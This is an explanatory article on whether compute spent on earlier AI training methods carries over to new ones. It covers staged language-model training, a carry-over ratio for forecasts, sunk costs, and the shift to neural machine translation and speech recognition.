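# Does AI training compute carry over when the training method changes?

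## How language models are trained in stages, and why this matters for forecasts

A large language model is a computer program that produces text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. Developers train it by running software that adjusts it over a vast number of examples, rather than writing its rules by hand. Training happens in stages. The first stage has usually taken most of the computation, or compute, and the later stages start from the model it produced.

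New AI methods have not always built on earlier work in this way. When translation software moved to neural networks in the mid-2010s, developers discarded the older systems. So whenever a new training method appears, people who forecast AI progress from compute must decide whether to keep counting the compute used for the old one.

### Weights, tokens and FLOP

The core of a language model is a neural network. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey to which more than 100 experts contributed, describe it as layers of small connected processing units that loosely resemble the neurons of a brain. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, and large models have many billions of weights. Training changes only these numbers, so a trained model is in practice a very large file of weights. One stage of training can build on another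 because a developer can copy that file, store it and continue training from it a year later.

The network handles text in tokens, short pieces that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words or punctuation marks. In next-token prediction, it uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. To write a sentence, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

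Developers also use the network's predictions to train it. Suppose the text reads "She put the kettle on" and, after "kettle", the network gives "on" a probability of 0.1. The training software calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.6, the penalty would have been only about 0.5. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the goal as maximising the average of log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each token given all the tokens before it, with every token counting equally. Because the text itself contains the right answer at each step, nobody has to label it, and developers can train on trillions of tokens.

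Each of these steps is arithmetic, and compute is the number of additions and multiplications involved, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, applied it in a 2025 article on reasoning models. By this rule, training a network with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and Epoch AI assumes that large training runs get about 30% of that in practice. At that rate, the job would take more than 600 years on one chip and less than two weeks on 20,000. Bengio and colleagues say pretraining runs take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

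Running a finished model is called inference. It leaves the weights unchanged and takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, so a 1,000-token reply from the same network takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, about 30 billion times less than training did. The developer pays for training once and for inference with every question. The inference bill has grown with reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, but forecasters usually mean training compute when they refer to a model's compute.

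### The usual stages

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), a research post, gives the standard sequence as pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model produces attempts of its own, something scores them, and the training software makes the high-scoring kind more probable. The scores can come from human judgement or from an automatic check, and if these count separately, the sequence has four stages:

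1. Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the network to predict the next token over a very large body of text, which yields a base model with broad knowledge and fluent language.
2. Instruction tuning trains the base model on example requests and good answers, so that it responds to a request where it would otherwise just continue the text.
3. Preference training pushes the model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgements, prefer.
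4. Reasoning RL rewards the model for reaching answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem or code that passes its tests, and so makes it better at problems with many steps.

Everything after pretraining is called post-training. Instruction tuning is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and reasoning RL is also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

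All four stages update the same weights. Pretraining starts from random values, and each later stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. Wang and colleagues write the updates for all four stages as a single formula, in which the stages differ mainly in the source of the text and the importance given to each token.

Training in practice is less orderly than the list suggests. In the talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who works on openly published models, describes modern post-training as many rounds in which the model writes new answers and then trains on their scores. A developer can also build several products from one base model. According to *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 share a base model, as do OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If so, all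 the improvement within each pair came from post-training.

### Why forecasters count compute

Predicting when AI will reach some ability, such as doing a month of programming work without help, requires a quantity that changes steadily enough to extrapolate. Compute has been the best candidate. Bengio and colleagues attribute the advances of the past decade largely to larger training runs. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that OpenAI increased its pretraining by a factor of about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and that new abilities came from doing more or less the same thing at a larger scale. Scaling has continued since then, and OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came from its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 chips (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era,"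 OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

A forecast of this kind has two parts. The forecaster first estimates a compute requirement, the least compute with which a given method reaches the ability. She then projects how much compute the largest developers will be able to spend in each coming year. The forecast date is the year in which the projection overtakes the requirement. (Better algorithms bring the date forward, because they reach the same result with less compute, and serious forecasts allow for them.)

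A compute requirement is defined for a given training method. To estimate it, a forecaster looks at how models improved as developers trained them with more compute, and extends the curve. But developers trained all those models with the same method. If they change it, the curve may be a poor guide to further progress.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's base models predict the next token, measured by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of four is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He infers that OpenAI's progress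 in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Perplexity has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

So a forecaster who tracked only pretraining would have recorded a near standstill during a period when an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Total training compute would also have misled her. Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that OpenAI prioritized scaling post-training because it gave better marginal returns, but could not yet scale it to the size of GPT-4.5's training.

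The perplexity graph is imperfect evidence. OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out text to test on. After GPT-4, it also changed how it splits text into tokens, and the graph may not correct for that. Ord suspects that the flat stretch is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

Pachocki draws a different lesson from the same years. In his account, the base model already has latent abilities, and the later stages bring them out. He writes that GPT-4 could make productive use of written-out reasoning steps, which prompted OpenAI to train for that ability directly and led to today's reasoning models. If he is right, reasoning RL was a new method that depended on pretraining having gone far enough, and any estimate of what reasoning models need should include GPT-4's pretraining. Mowshowitz's reading is compatible with this, since post-training can account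 for nearly all the progress over three years and still depend on the base model. The two readings differ on where a forecaster should look for the next gain.

### Two forecasters and one new method

Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Owen, want to predict when AI will gain the same ability. They agree that the largest training run today takes 10²⁷ FLOP and that this amount grows fourfold a year. The growth rate is Epoch AI's 2025 figure for frontier training compute; the other numbers in this example are invented. Then a research group announces a new training method with promising early results.

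Ruth treats the new method as one more stage. Developers will apply it to a base model, so she adds its compute to the compute for pretraining. The base model takes 10²⁷ FLOP and she estimates that the new stage will take 4 × 10²⁷, for a total of 5 × 10²⁷. If the compute of the largest run grows fourfold each year from 10²⁷ FLOP, it will reach that total in log 5 / log 4 years, or about 1.2.

Owen expects the new method to replace pretraining and thinks the weights of existing base models will be of no use to it. He therefore leaves pretraining compute out of his estimate and considers how much the method would need to teach a network everything, including language, starting from random weights. From only a few small experiments, he estimates 10³⁰ FLOP, a thousand times the compute of today's largest run. If the compute of the largest run grows fourfold each year, it will reach that level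 in almost exactly five years.

Ruth's and Owen's dates are nearly four years apart, although they agree on the chips, the budgets and the ability. The gap depends only on the ratio of their two compute requirements, here 200, and on the growth rate. With fourfold annual growth, it is log 200 / log 4, or 3.8 years, and each factor of ten in the requirement moves the date by about 20 months. If growth slowed to a doubling every year, the same estimates would put their dates 7.6 years apart.

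Restarting the compute count from zero does not always give a later date. If Owen had judged that the new method needs only 10²⁷ FLOP from scratch, he would expect the ability right away, and Ruth's date would be more than a year later than his. His main difficulty is that he can no longer use years of measurements on pretraining, so he has to estimate the new requirement from a handful of early results, and his error bars are far wider than Ruth's. Developers can run either method on the chips they already own, so Owen and Ruth disagree only about whether to count the operations those chips have already performed.

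Training practice in late 2026 fits Ruth's way of counting. Frontier models still begin with pretraining, and reinforcement learning (RL) takes a growing share of the compute. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes RL as a way of adapting a pretrained model. In one extreme case, the coding-software company Cursor stated in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that post-training this model had taken more compute than pretraining its base.

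## What it means for compute requirements to compound, to reset or to become a prerequisite

Ruth and Owen disagreed about whether the compute behind today's base models still counts once a new method arrives. Three quantities pin the disagreement down, all of them for one fixed level of ability:

- B is the compute that developers have already spent under the old method, such as the pretraining of a base model.
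- M is the new-method compute a developer needs if she has the models that B produced.
- S is the new-method compute she needs if she starts without them.

The old compute saves her S − M. The carry-over ratio, (S − M) / B, is the amount of new-method compute that each unit of old compute saves. The notation is specific to this reference. S is defined for a developer who has today's chips and knowledge and lacks only the old models and any data they produced. Without that condition, S would include the compute needed to rediscover how to train large networks, and nearly every ratio would be enormous.

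### Worked cases

Let B be 100 and M be 10, in any unit of compute. If S is also 10, the old models don't help, so the ratio is 0 and the change of method is a reset. If S is 60, the old compute saves 50 and the ratio is 0.5. This is a head start, because the new method needs less compute with the old models but could do without them. If S is 1,000, the saving is 990 and the ratio is 9.9.

A developer who has no pretrained base can use S compute on the new method alone or B + M on both stages, and the two-stage route uses less compute exactly when the ratio is above 1. At a ratio of 9.9, she should pretrain a base even if she has no other use for it, because the total compute is 110 instead of 1,000. At 0.5, she should not pretrain a base for this method alone, because she would use 100 to save 50. A developer who already has the base should use it at either ratio.

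When no feasible S exists, the ratio has no value and B is a prerequisite. Feasibility depends on the budget, so a base can stop being a prerequisite as budgets grow. If the largest run any budget allows is 150, an S of 1,000 is out of reach and the base is a prerequisite in practice. With budgets growing fourfold a year, 1,000 comes within reach in about 16 months, and the same base is then a very valuable head start. S can also be infeasible because the new method needs more examples than exist.

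### Measured cases

The closest published quantity to S − M is what *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) calls effective data transferred. The paper compares networks trained on Python code from random weights with networks first pretrained on ordinary text, and estimates how much extra Python a from-scratch network would need to predict code as well as a pretrained one. With 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python to learn from, the from-scratch network would have needed about 300 million more characters, roughly 1,000 times what it had.

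The pretraining text was 24 billion characters long, so the carry-over ratio, measured in characters, is only about 0.01. Pretraining was still well worth having, because a developer with only 300,000 characters of Python cannot train on 300 million. By the fitted formula, ten times as much Python raised the saving only about 1.5-fold, so pretraining mattered less as the amount of Python grew.

With plenty of Python training data, pretraining hurt instead of helping. Networks of a million weights did better when trained from scratch, and the pretrained ones never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much data as they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. It is a negative carry-over, although they did not tune the training for the purpose and think larger networks might behave differently.

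Reinforcement learning on Atari video games gives a cleaner example. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) took a game-playing network that had trained on 200 million frames, or screen images, and continued its training with a newer optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. After 20 million more frames, it matched a network trained from scratch with the newer optimiser for 400 million. Both networks have the same shape, so frames are a fair measure of compute. B is 200, M is 20 and S is 400, which makes the ratio (S − M)/B equal to 1.9. The old training saved more compute than it used, so it would have been worth doing for this purpose alone. But changing the optimiser is a much smaller step than the changes of method forecasters worry about.

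Any such figure also depends on the level of ability chosen for the measurement. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) warns of this for "time to threshold", the training time a learner needs to reach a set score, and notes that using a range of thresholds gives a curve instead of a single number. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run, a network that had learned from an older one was ahead for the first 10 million steps, and then a network trained from scratch caught up. Learning from the older network therefore saved training steps in reaching a modest running speed, but almost none in reaching the best speed either network reached.

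### Three meanings of compounding

People who say that compute compounds across methods can mean at least three things, and a forecaster needs to know which.

The simplest sense is that the compute for the two stages adds up to B + M, as in Ruth's sum. This holds as a matter of arithmetic whenever developers apply one stage to the output of another, whatever the ratio.

A stronger claim is that a better base makes each later unit of compute more effective, so that M shrinks as B grows. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training (2026)* reports this pattern in chess-playing language models, where rewards during reinforcement learning rose at a rate roughly proportional to the amount of pretraining. Suppose that doubling the base halves M. If B is 100 and M is 10, doubling the base uses another 100 units of compute to save 5. If M is 400, the same 100 units save 200. Doubling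 the base reduces total compute only when M is more than twice B, so a better base becomes more worthwhile as the later stages grow.

There is a limit to what a better base can do. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fitted the error of a pretrained model on a new kind of text to the formula

L = (A·p⁻ᵅ + G)·f⁻ᵝ + E

where p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of new data and E is the error that no training removes. As p grows, A·p⁻ᵅ falls towards zero and G, the "transfer gap", stays. Barnett used a model of 2.8 billion weights with 143,000 pretraining steps behind it. At that point the fitted pretraining term is about 0.04 for recent mathematics papers, against a gap of 0.17, so unlimited further pretraining could shrink the bracket by about a fifth. For an encyclopedia of invented people, the term is 0.05 and the gap 2.57, and further pretraining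 could remove about 2%. These fits rest on tiny samples of new text, at most 1,100 tokens, and Barnett warns against extrapolating them to commercial models. The formula does show how M can have a floor that no base, however large, will lower.

Compute becomes a prerequisite when earlier models help to train later ones. The earlier models generate training examples, score answers or act as teachers for a new network that shares none of their weights. The new network benefits from the compute used to train them, but that compute isn't counted in its own training, so a forecaster who adds up only the new network's training stages will miss it.

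### What can carry over

Compute used to train old models can carry over to a new method through those models' weights or outputs. Developers also keep the know-how they gained and the hardware they bought.

Reusing a trained network's weights is the most direct way to carry training compute over, but also the most restrictive, because continued training normally requires keeping the same architecture, the arrangement of units and connections. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, its system for the video game Dota 2, for ten months while its designers kept changing it. To avoid starting again, they used what they called surgery to convert the trained network into a larger one. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this technique works only for certain enlargements and cannot convert a network into just any other kind.

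Outputs carry over more easily. Agarwal and colleagues transferred what their Atari network had learned to a much deeper network with a different learning algorithm. They had the new network imitate the old one's choices, then gradually withdrew the imitation. With several existing methods, the new network's score collapsed during the withdrawal. With the researchers' own method, it needed 50 million frames to nearly match what it would otherwise have reached at 100 million. The 50 million frames saved would have taken 48 hours on one chip, and the old network's 220 million frames would have taken about 92 hours at the speed the researchers give for such training. Each hour of chip time spent on the old network therefore saved roughly half an hour on the new one, leaving aside the time the new network spent studying the old one's recordings. In this one pair of experiments, old compute was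 worth about a quarter as much when it had to carry over to a different architecture.

Know-how covers what developers learn by running large training jobs, such as which settings fail, how to keep thousands of chips working together and what data to leave out. *Background Information on Sunk Costs*, an appendix to Canada's merger guidelines, describes similar learning in manufacturing. A new firm may need several years to debug its plant, and if learning never stops, it may have no realistic prospect of catching up. Hardware usually carries over in full, as it did for both Ruth and Owen.

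A change of method can reset one of these and keep the others. For example, developers of neural machine translation discarded the earlier systems but kept the translated texts used to train them. Those texts are not carriers of compute, because human translators made them. The carry-over ratio covers only weights and outputs, because S already assumes the newcomer has today's knowledge and chips. Firms that ran the old method can therefore have a large advantage even if the ratio is zero.

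### Incumbents, newcomers and sunk costs

Economists define a sunk cost as one that a firm cannot recover, even by leaving the market. The OECD's *Barriers to Entry* (2006), a collection of papers on competition policy, gives research and advertising as examples. The usual advice is to ignore sunk costs when making decisions. That advice is right for a developer who already has a base model, because she is deciding whether to use another 10 and cannot recover the 100 either way.

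Ignoring compute that has already been spent misleads a forecaster who wants to know how much compute an ability requires. A base model can be a prerequisite that its owner has already trained but that anyone starting from scratch still needs. The same ability then has two compute requirements, one for developers who have a base model and one for those who don't.

| S, with B = 100 and M = 10 | Carry-over ratio | Incumbent needs | Newcomer's cheapest route |
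|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10, new method alone |
| 60 | 0.5 | 10 | 60, new method alone |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 10 | 110, base first |
| None feasible | No value | 10 | 110, base first |

A reset puts the newcomer level with the incumbent, at least in compute. In the bottom two rows, she needs 11 times as much compute as the incumbent. If their budgets are equal and grow fourfold a year, she reaches the same ability about 21 months later. Forecasts are usually about the first developer to reach an ability. That will probably be an incumbent, so M is often the right number to use. Ruth's new stage was much larger than the base, so leaving the base out would have brought the date forward by only two months.

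Competition economists have argued for decades over whether such a gap is a barrier to entry. George Stigler counted only costs that entrants must bear and incumbents do not, so the gap would not qualify, because today's incumbents once paid for pretraining too. The OECD's background note objects that sunk costs still deter entrants, because the incumbent has already paid them and the entrant has not. Baumol and Willig (1981), in *Fixed Costs, Sunk Costs, Entry Barriers, and Sustainability of Monopoly*, argue that sunk costs are barriers but fixed costs, however large, are not. Their distinction suits base models well, because a newcomer who can rent a base, or download one that its developer has released, avoids the sunk cost and faces a requirement much closer to the incumbent's.

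The newcomer's 100 is only an estimate of the compute needed to rebuild the base. Better algorithms may let her make an equally good one with less. She may also need more if the incumbent's model was built through a long series of reuses, each starting from the last. Agarwal and colleagues concede that, with their own approach, reproducing a system from the beginning means repeating the earlier work too, and could take more compute than training one from scratch.

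Researchers have long measured transfer, the reuse of earlier learning on a new task, in two ways. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes "weak transfer", which counts only the training on the new task, and "strong transfer", which also counts the earlier training. Weak transfer succeeds when the carry-over ratio is above 0, and strong transfer when it is above 1. Taylor and Stone observed in 2009 that most of the methods they surveyed left out the earlier training. Readers who see a claim that a new method needs little compute should check whether the figure includes earlier training.

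### Three tests

People often judge whether compute used for an earlier training method still matters by how a new system happened to be built. Three tests give a better answer.

1. Remove the base. Train with the new method from random weights and see whether it works at all.
2. Find the replacement cost. Ask how much additional new-method compute would make up for the missing base at the same level of ability.
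3. Change the base. When a developer moves to a new base model, check whether the gain from the later stages comes along or whether she has to pay for it again.

The obvious experiment is to remove the base, and researchers have run versions of it on language models, but it is easy to conclude too much from a failure. Agarwal and colleagues trained three kinds of network from scratch to steer simulated stratospheric balloons, for 10 to 12 hours each. None matched an existing controller that had trained for 40 days on a far larger system. That puts S above 12 hours on their machine, but it is far from proof that the old controller was a prerequisite.

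The replacement cost determines whether a base is a head start or a prerequisite, and it is the hardest of the three to measure. When S is large, nobody will pay to observe it, so forecasters are left in Owen's position.

If the gain from M, the compute that developers are spending now, does not survive a change of base, developers have to spend M again each generation, and only the pretraining recipe improves from one generation to the next. If the gain does survive, through outputs or know-how, improvements from the later stages accumulate as well. In the balloon experiments, the gain partly carried over. Two networks with new architectures learned from the old controller. One matched it and the other beat it, but neither did as well as the old controller did after further training. The researchers suspect that the old controller's weights held experience from a wider region than the new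 networks had seen, and they no longer had the recordings that would have passed it on.

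## Machine translation and speech recognition: two changes of method that discarded the old systems

Machine translation and speech recognition nearly started over between about 2010 and 2016, when developers replaced statistical systems they had refined for decades with neural networks. The compute used to train the old translation models did almost nothing to reduce the compute the new ones needed. In speech recognition, the earlier compute helped for a few years, because researchers used the old recognisers to label the recordings they trained the new ones on.

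### How phrase-based translation worked

A phrase-based system translates by looking up short runs of words and putting the pieces in a good order. Its builders started with a parallel corpus, a large body of text matched sentence by sentence with its translation. A word-alignment program estimated which words in each pair of sentences corresponded. The builders then collected and counted the pairs of phrases that fitted the alignment. If the Spanish phrase "la casa" appeared 1,000 times and was paired with "the house" 700 times, the phrase table gave that translation a probability of 0.7.

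The second component was a language model, which scored how natural a piece of English was. It was also a table of counts, showing how often each word had followed the few words before it. Building it required only English text, so developers could use far more text for it than for the phrase table.

The system then translated a sentence by searching for the highest-scoring translation. For "la casa verde", suppose the phrase table gives the pieces "the", "house" and "green" a combined probability of 0.5 in any order. The language model gives "the house green" a probability of 10⁻⁹ and "the green house" 10⁻⁶, and changing the word order multiplies the score by 0.1. The total scores are 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 5 × 10⁻⁸, so the system chooses "the green house". A long sentence has too many possible translations to score them all, so the software kept only the most promising partial ones as it went, a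 shortcut called beam search. Developers also tuned the weight of each score and added special components, for example to split German compound words.

### One network in place of all the parts

Researchers first used neural networks in machine translation as components of phrase-based systems, for example to score phrases. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) point out in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that these hybrids kept the phrase-based core and its shortcomings. Their network for Google replaced the phrase table, the language model and the reordering rules together.

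It has an encoder, a decoder and an attention mechanism between them. The encoder reads the source sentence and produces a list of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token. The decoder writes the translation one token at a time. Before each token, the attention mechanism gives every source vector a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes the decoder the weighted average of the vectors:

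a = Σₜ pₜxₜ, with pₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Here xₜ is the vector for source token t and sₜ is its score. For a three-token sentence with scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the decoder draws mostly on the first token. A small network, trained jointly with the rest of the model, computes the scores. The model is trained to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but it also receives the source sentence as input.

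Google's network had eight encoder layers and eight decoder layers, each with 1,024 units. The layers were LSTMs, which read a sequence step by step and keep a memory of what they have read. Wu and colleagues set every weight to a random value at the start, so nothing from the phrase-based system went into the network. The model was too large to train quickly on one chip, so they spread each copy over eight GPUs and ran 12 copies in parallel, using 96 Nvidia K80s in all. Training an English–French model on 36 million sentence pairs took about six days. A K80 peaks at a little under 10¹³ FLOP per second. If the chips delivered 30% of that, the run took roughly 10²⁰ FLOP. Pretraining a network with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 60,000 times as much.

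Wu and colleagues reported that the new system made 60% fewer translation errors than the old service. This figure is the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new one closed, based on scores from 0 to 6 given by people fluent in both languages. For Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, closing 60% of the gap. Across six language directions, the share ranged from 58% (English to Chinese) to 87% (English to Spanish). The test used 500 isolated sentences per language pair, from Wikipedia and news sites, and Wu and colleagues left longer and harder texts for later work.

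Google also tried a second stage of training that resembled today's post-training. Starting from the trained network, it used reinforcement learning to reward translations that overlapped more with a human translation. On English–French, this took about three days and raised the score on BLEU, the standard automatic measure of this overlap (0 to 100, higher is better), from 38.95 to 39.92. The reward was too weak to improve the scores human raters gave, which averaged 4.46 before and 4.44 after, and Google left the stage out of its production experiments.

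### How much text the new method needed

A neural system was worse than a phrase-based one until it had enough parallel text. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much it needed to do better. They trained both kinds of system on 385.7 million words of English with Spanish translations, then on a half, a quarter and so on down to 1/1,024 of that text, and compared BLEU scores.

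| Parallel text (English words) | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

The neural system overtook the older one at about 15 million words of training data. With the smallest sample, it wrote fluent Spanish that had nothing to do with the source. It turned "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into a phrase about a coordinating body for an announcement of self-determination. Anyone who had compared the methods on half a million words would have rejected the one that did better with more data, and Owen risks the same mistake because his experiments are few and small.

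A forecaster who extended the phrase-based system's learning curve in 2014 would also have been badly wrong about when translation would reach the neural system's score of 31.1, however carefully she had measured the curve. The phrase-based system gained 3.7 points over the last four doublings of the text, a little over 0.9 per doubling. At that rate, it would have needed about eight times as much parallel text to reach 31.1.

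Koehn and Knowles found that the neural system did worse than the phrase-based system on sentences longer than about 60 tokens, and that it did very poorly on kinds of text it had not been trained on. When both were trained on medical documents and tested on legal ones, the neural system scored 3.9 and the phrase-based system scored 10.2.

Neural translation was the better method, but for some years it made less use than phrase-based systems of ordinary text in one language, which is far more plentiful than translations. When Koehn and Knowles gave the phrase-based system a large language model built from 2 billion words, its score on the full data rose from 28.4 to 30.4, within a point of the neural system's score. Their neural system learned from parallel text alone.

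### Recognising speech with mixtures and Markov models

The older speech recognisers also combined separately built parts. The software cut a recording into short overlapping slices called frames, usually 100 a second, and reduced each to a few dozen numbers describing its sound. A pronunciation dictionary listed each word as a sequence of phones, the basic sounds of a language. A hidden Markov model represented each phone as a chain of states, normally three for its beginning, middle and end, and allowed for speakers moving through them at varying speeds.

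The recogniser modelled the frames typical of each state with a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, a joint review by groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, describe one such recogniser for Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. It had 9,304 states with 40 curves each. Each curve had a centre and a spread in each of 39 dimensions, plus a weight, which makes 29.4 million numbers in all. To recognise speech, the software searched for the sentence with the best combined score from the mixtures, the Markov chains and a language model much like the one in phrase-based translation.

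Researchers had tried neural networks for this around 1990, with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output). According to Hinton and colleagues, the gains were too small to displace the mixtures, because the hardware and training methods of the time were inadequate for deeper networks and more data.

### The hybrid recogniser

About 20 years later, researchers replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network but kept the Markov chains, the dictionary, the language model and the search. The network took 11 frames at a time as input and output a probability for every state at the middle frame, but the rest of the recogniser needed the probability of the frame given the state. By Bayes' rule, dividing the network's output by the state's frequency gives that probability, up to a factor that is the same for every state and so does not affect the search.

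Hinton and colleagues compared error rates on five tasks. The rates are the percentage of words that were wrong, except for Bing, where they are the percentage of sentences with a mistake.

| Task | Training speech (hours) | Mixtures | Hybrid | Mixtures with more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, test set 1 | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 | 18.6 (2,000 hours) |
| Switchboard, test set 2 | 309 | 23.6 | 16.1 | 17.1 (2,000 hours) |
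| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 | |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 | |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | | 12.3 | 16.0 (far more hours) |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 | |

On Switchboard, the hybrid matched a mixture system that was trained on more than six times as much speech and also adapted to each speaker.

### Forced alignment as a scaffold

To train the network, the researchers needed to label every frame with the state the speaker was in, out of thousands of possible states. Human transcribers write down only words, and labelling 309 hours of telephone speech frame by frame, which comes to about 111 million labels, was impractical by hand. So the researchers ran the old recogniser on each recording, using the transcript of what the speaker had said, to find the most probable timing of every state. This procedure, called forced alignment, produced the labels used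 to train the new network.

The quality of the old speech recogniser affected the quality of the new one. In the Bing experiments, a more accurate old recogniser always produced labels that trained a more accurate network. On Switchboard, updating the alignment after the network's first training cut its error rate on test set 1 from 19.6% to 18.6%. Google used its existing recogniser to align the 5,870 hours of speech for Voice Input.

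The neural networks relied on the old system for their states as well as their labels. Its builders had grouped thousands of rare sound combinations into a manageable number of states. On the Bing task, networks that predicted these grouped states did clearly better than networks that predicted plain phones. For broadcast news, IBM's network also took as input sound measurements that the old pipeline had already adjusted for each speaker.

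At the scale of Switchboard, then, the old recogniser was a prerequisite for the hybrid.

### A first kind of pretraining

The early deep recognisers depended on another preliminary stage. Before training a network on the labels, researchers trained its layers one at a time to model the unlabelled sound data, and used the resulting weights as the starting point. They called this pretraining, although it has little to do with predicting the next token. It seemed essential at first, because deep networks that started from random weights trained badly.

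By 2012 pretraining had become optional. On Switchboard it lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point, and by less still in networks with five or more layers. Hinton and colleagues report that training from random weights worked much better than people had thought, as long as the researcher chose the scale of the random weights carefully and had plenty of labelled data. Part of pretraining's benefit had therefore been to make up for researchers not knowing how to start training well. An estimate of S based on whether training from scratch works today can become outdated, since S can fall when somebody finds a better way to start.

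### Training without an alignment

The next step was to drop the frame labels. In end-to-end training, one network maps the recording to text and learns only from recordings and their transcripts. The best-known technique is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For each frame, the network gives a probability for every letter and for a blank. A fixed rule merges repeated letters and then removes the blanks, so both "cc-aat" and "c-a-tt" become "cat", where a hyphen stands for a blank. The training software adds up the probabilities of all the frame sequences that reduce to the correct transcript, and adjusts the weights to raise that total. The total covers every possible timing, so the training data doesn't need to include when each letter was spoken.

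Hannun, Case and colleagues built such a system, *Deep Speech* (2014), at Baidu, the Chinese search company. It needed neither a pronunciation dictionary nor the concept of a phone. They trained it on several GPUs at once and created extra training recordings artificially. Its error rate on the full Hub5'00, a standard set of test conversations, was 16.0%, better than any published result at the time. The 16.1% in the table above is not directly comparable because it covers only the Switchboard part of that test. Its successor, *Deep Speech 2* (2015), handled both English and Mandarin, and its developers needed essentially no expert knowledge of either language.

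For a few years, training a new speech recogniser had required the old one. Deep Speech removed that requirement with a better training method.

### How clean the breaks were

Of the four ways compute could carry over, reusing weights worked worst. No parameter of a phrase table or a Gaussian mixture ended up in a neural network. In speech recognition, the old systems' outputs did carry over, as neural networks trained on labels those systems had produced by forced alignment.

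Even in translation, the break was not complete at first. Early neural systems handled rare words badly, and some developers borrowed a word-alignment program of the kind used to build phrase tables. It helped the software match each unknown output word to a source word, which it could then copy or translate. Wu and colleagues list scores for two earlier English–French networks with and without this step. It raised one from 31.5 to 33.1 BLEU and the other from 37.7 to 39.2, slightly above the 38.95 of Google's own single model. Google did without the aligner by splitting rare words into common fragments, a method it took from its own recogniser for Japanese and Korean speech.

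The data carried over almost unchanged. Koehn and Knowles trained both kinds of translation system on the same text, and the Switchboard recordings were used to train both the mixtures and the hybrids. Google's internal collections of translated text were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public ones, and the company kept that advantage over newcomers after its phrase tables became useless. Benchmarks and tools also carried over. Google computed BLEU for its neural system with a script from Moses, the phrase-based toolkit that Koehn and Knowles used as their example of the old method.

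Hardware carried over less well than usual. Developers trained mixture models on large clusters of ordinary computers, and Hinton and colleagues said the biggest disadvantage of deep networks was that they were harder to train on such clusters. A GPU sped up network training by a factor of 10 to 100, so teams needed new machines. Google also had to make the finished translation network fast enough for a public service. Translating about 6,000 sentences took 22 minutes on a machine with two conventional processors and a little over six minutes on one with Google's own TPU chip.

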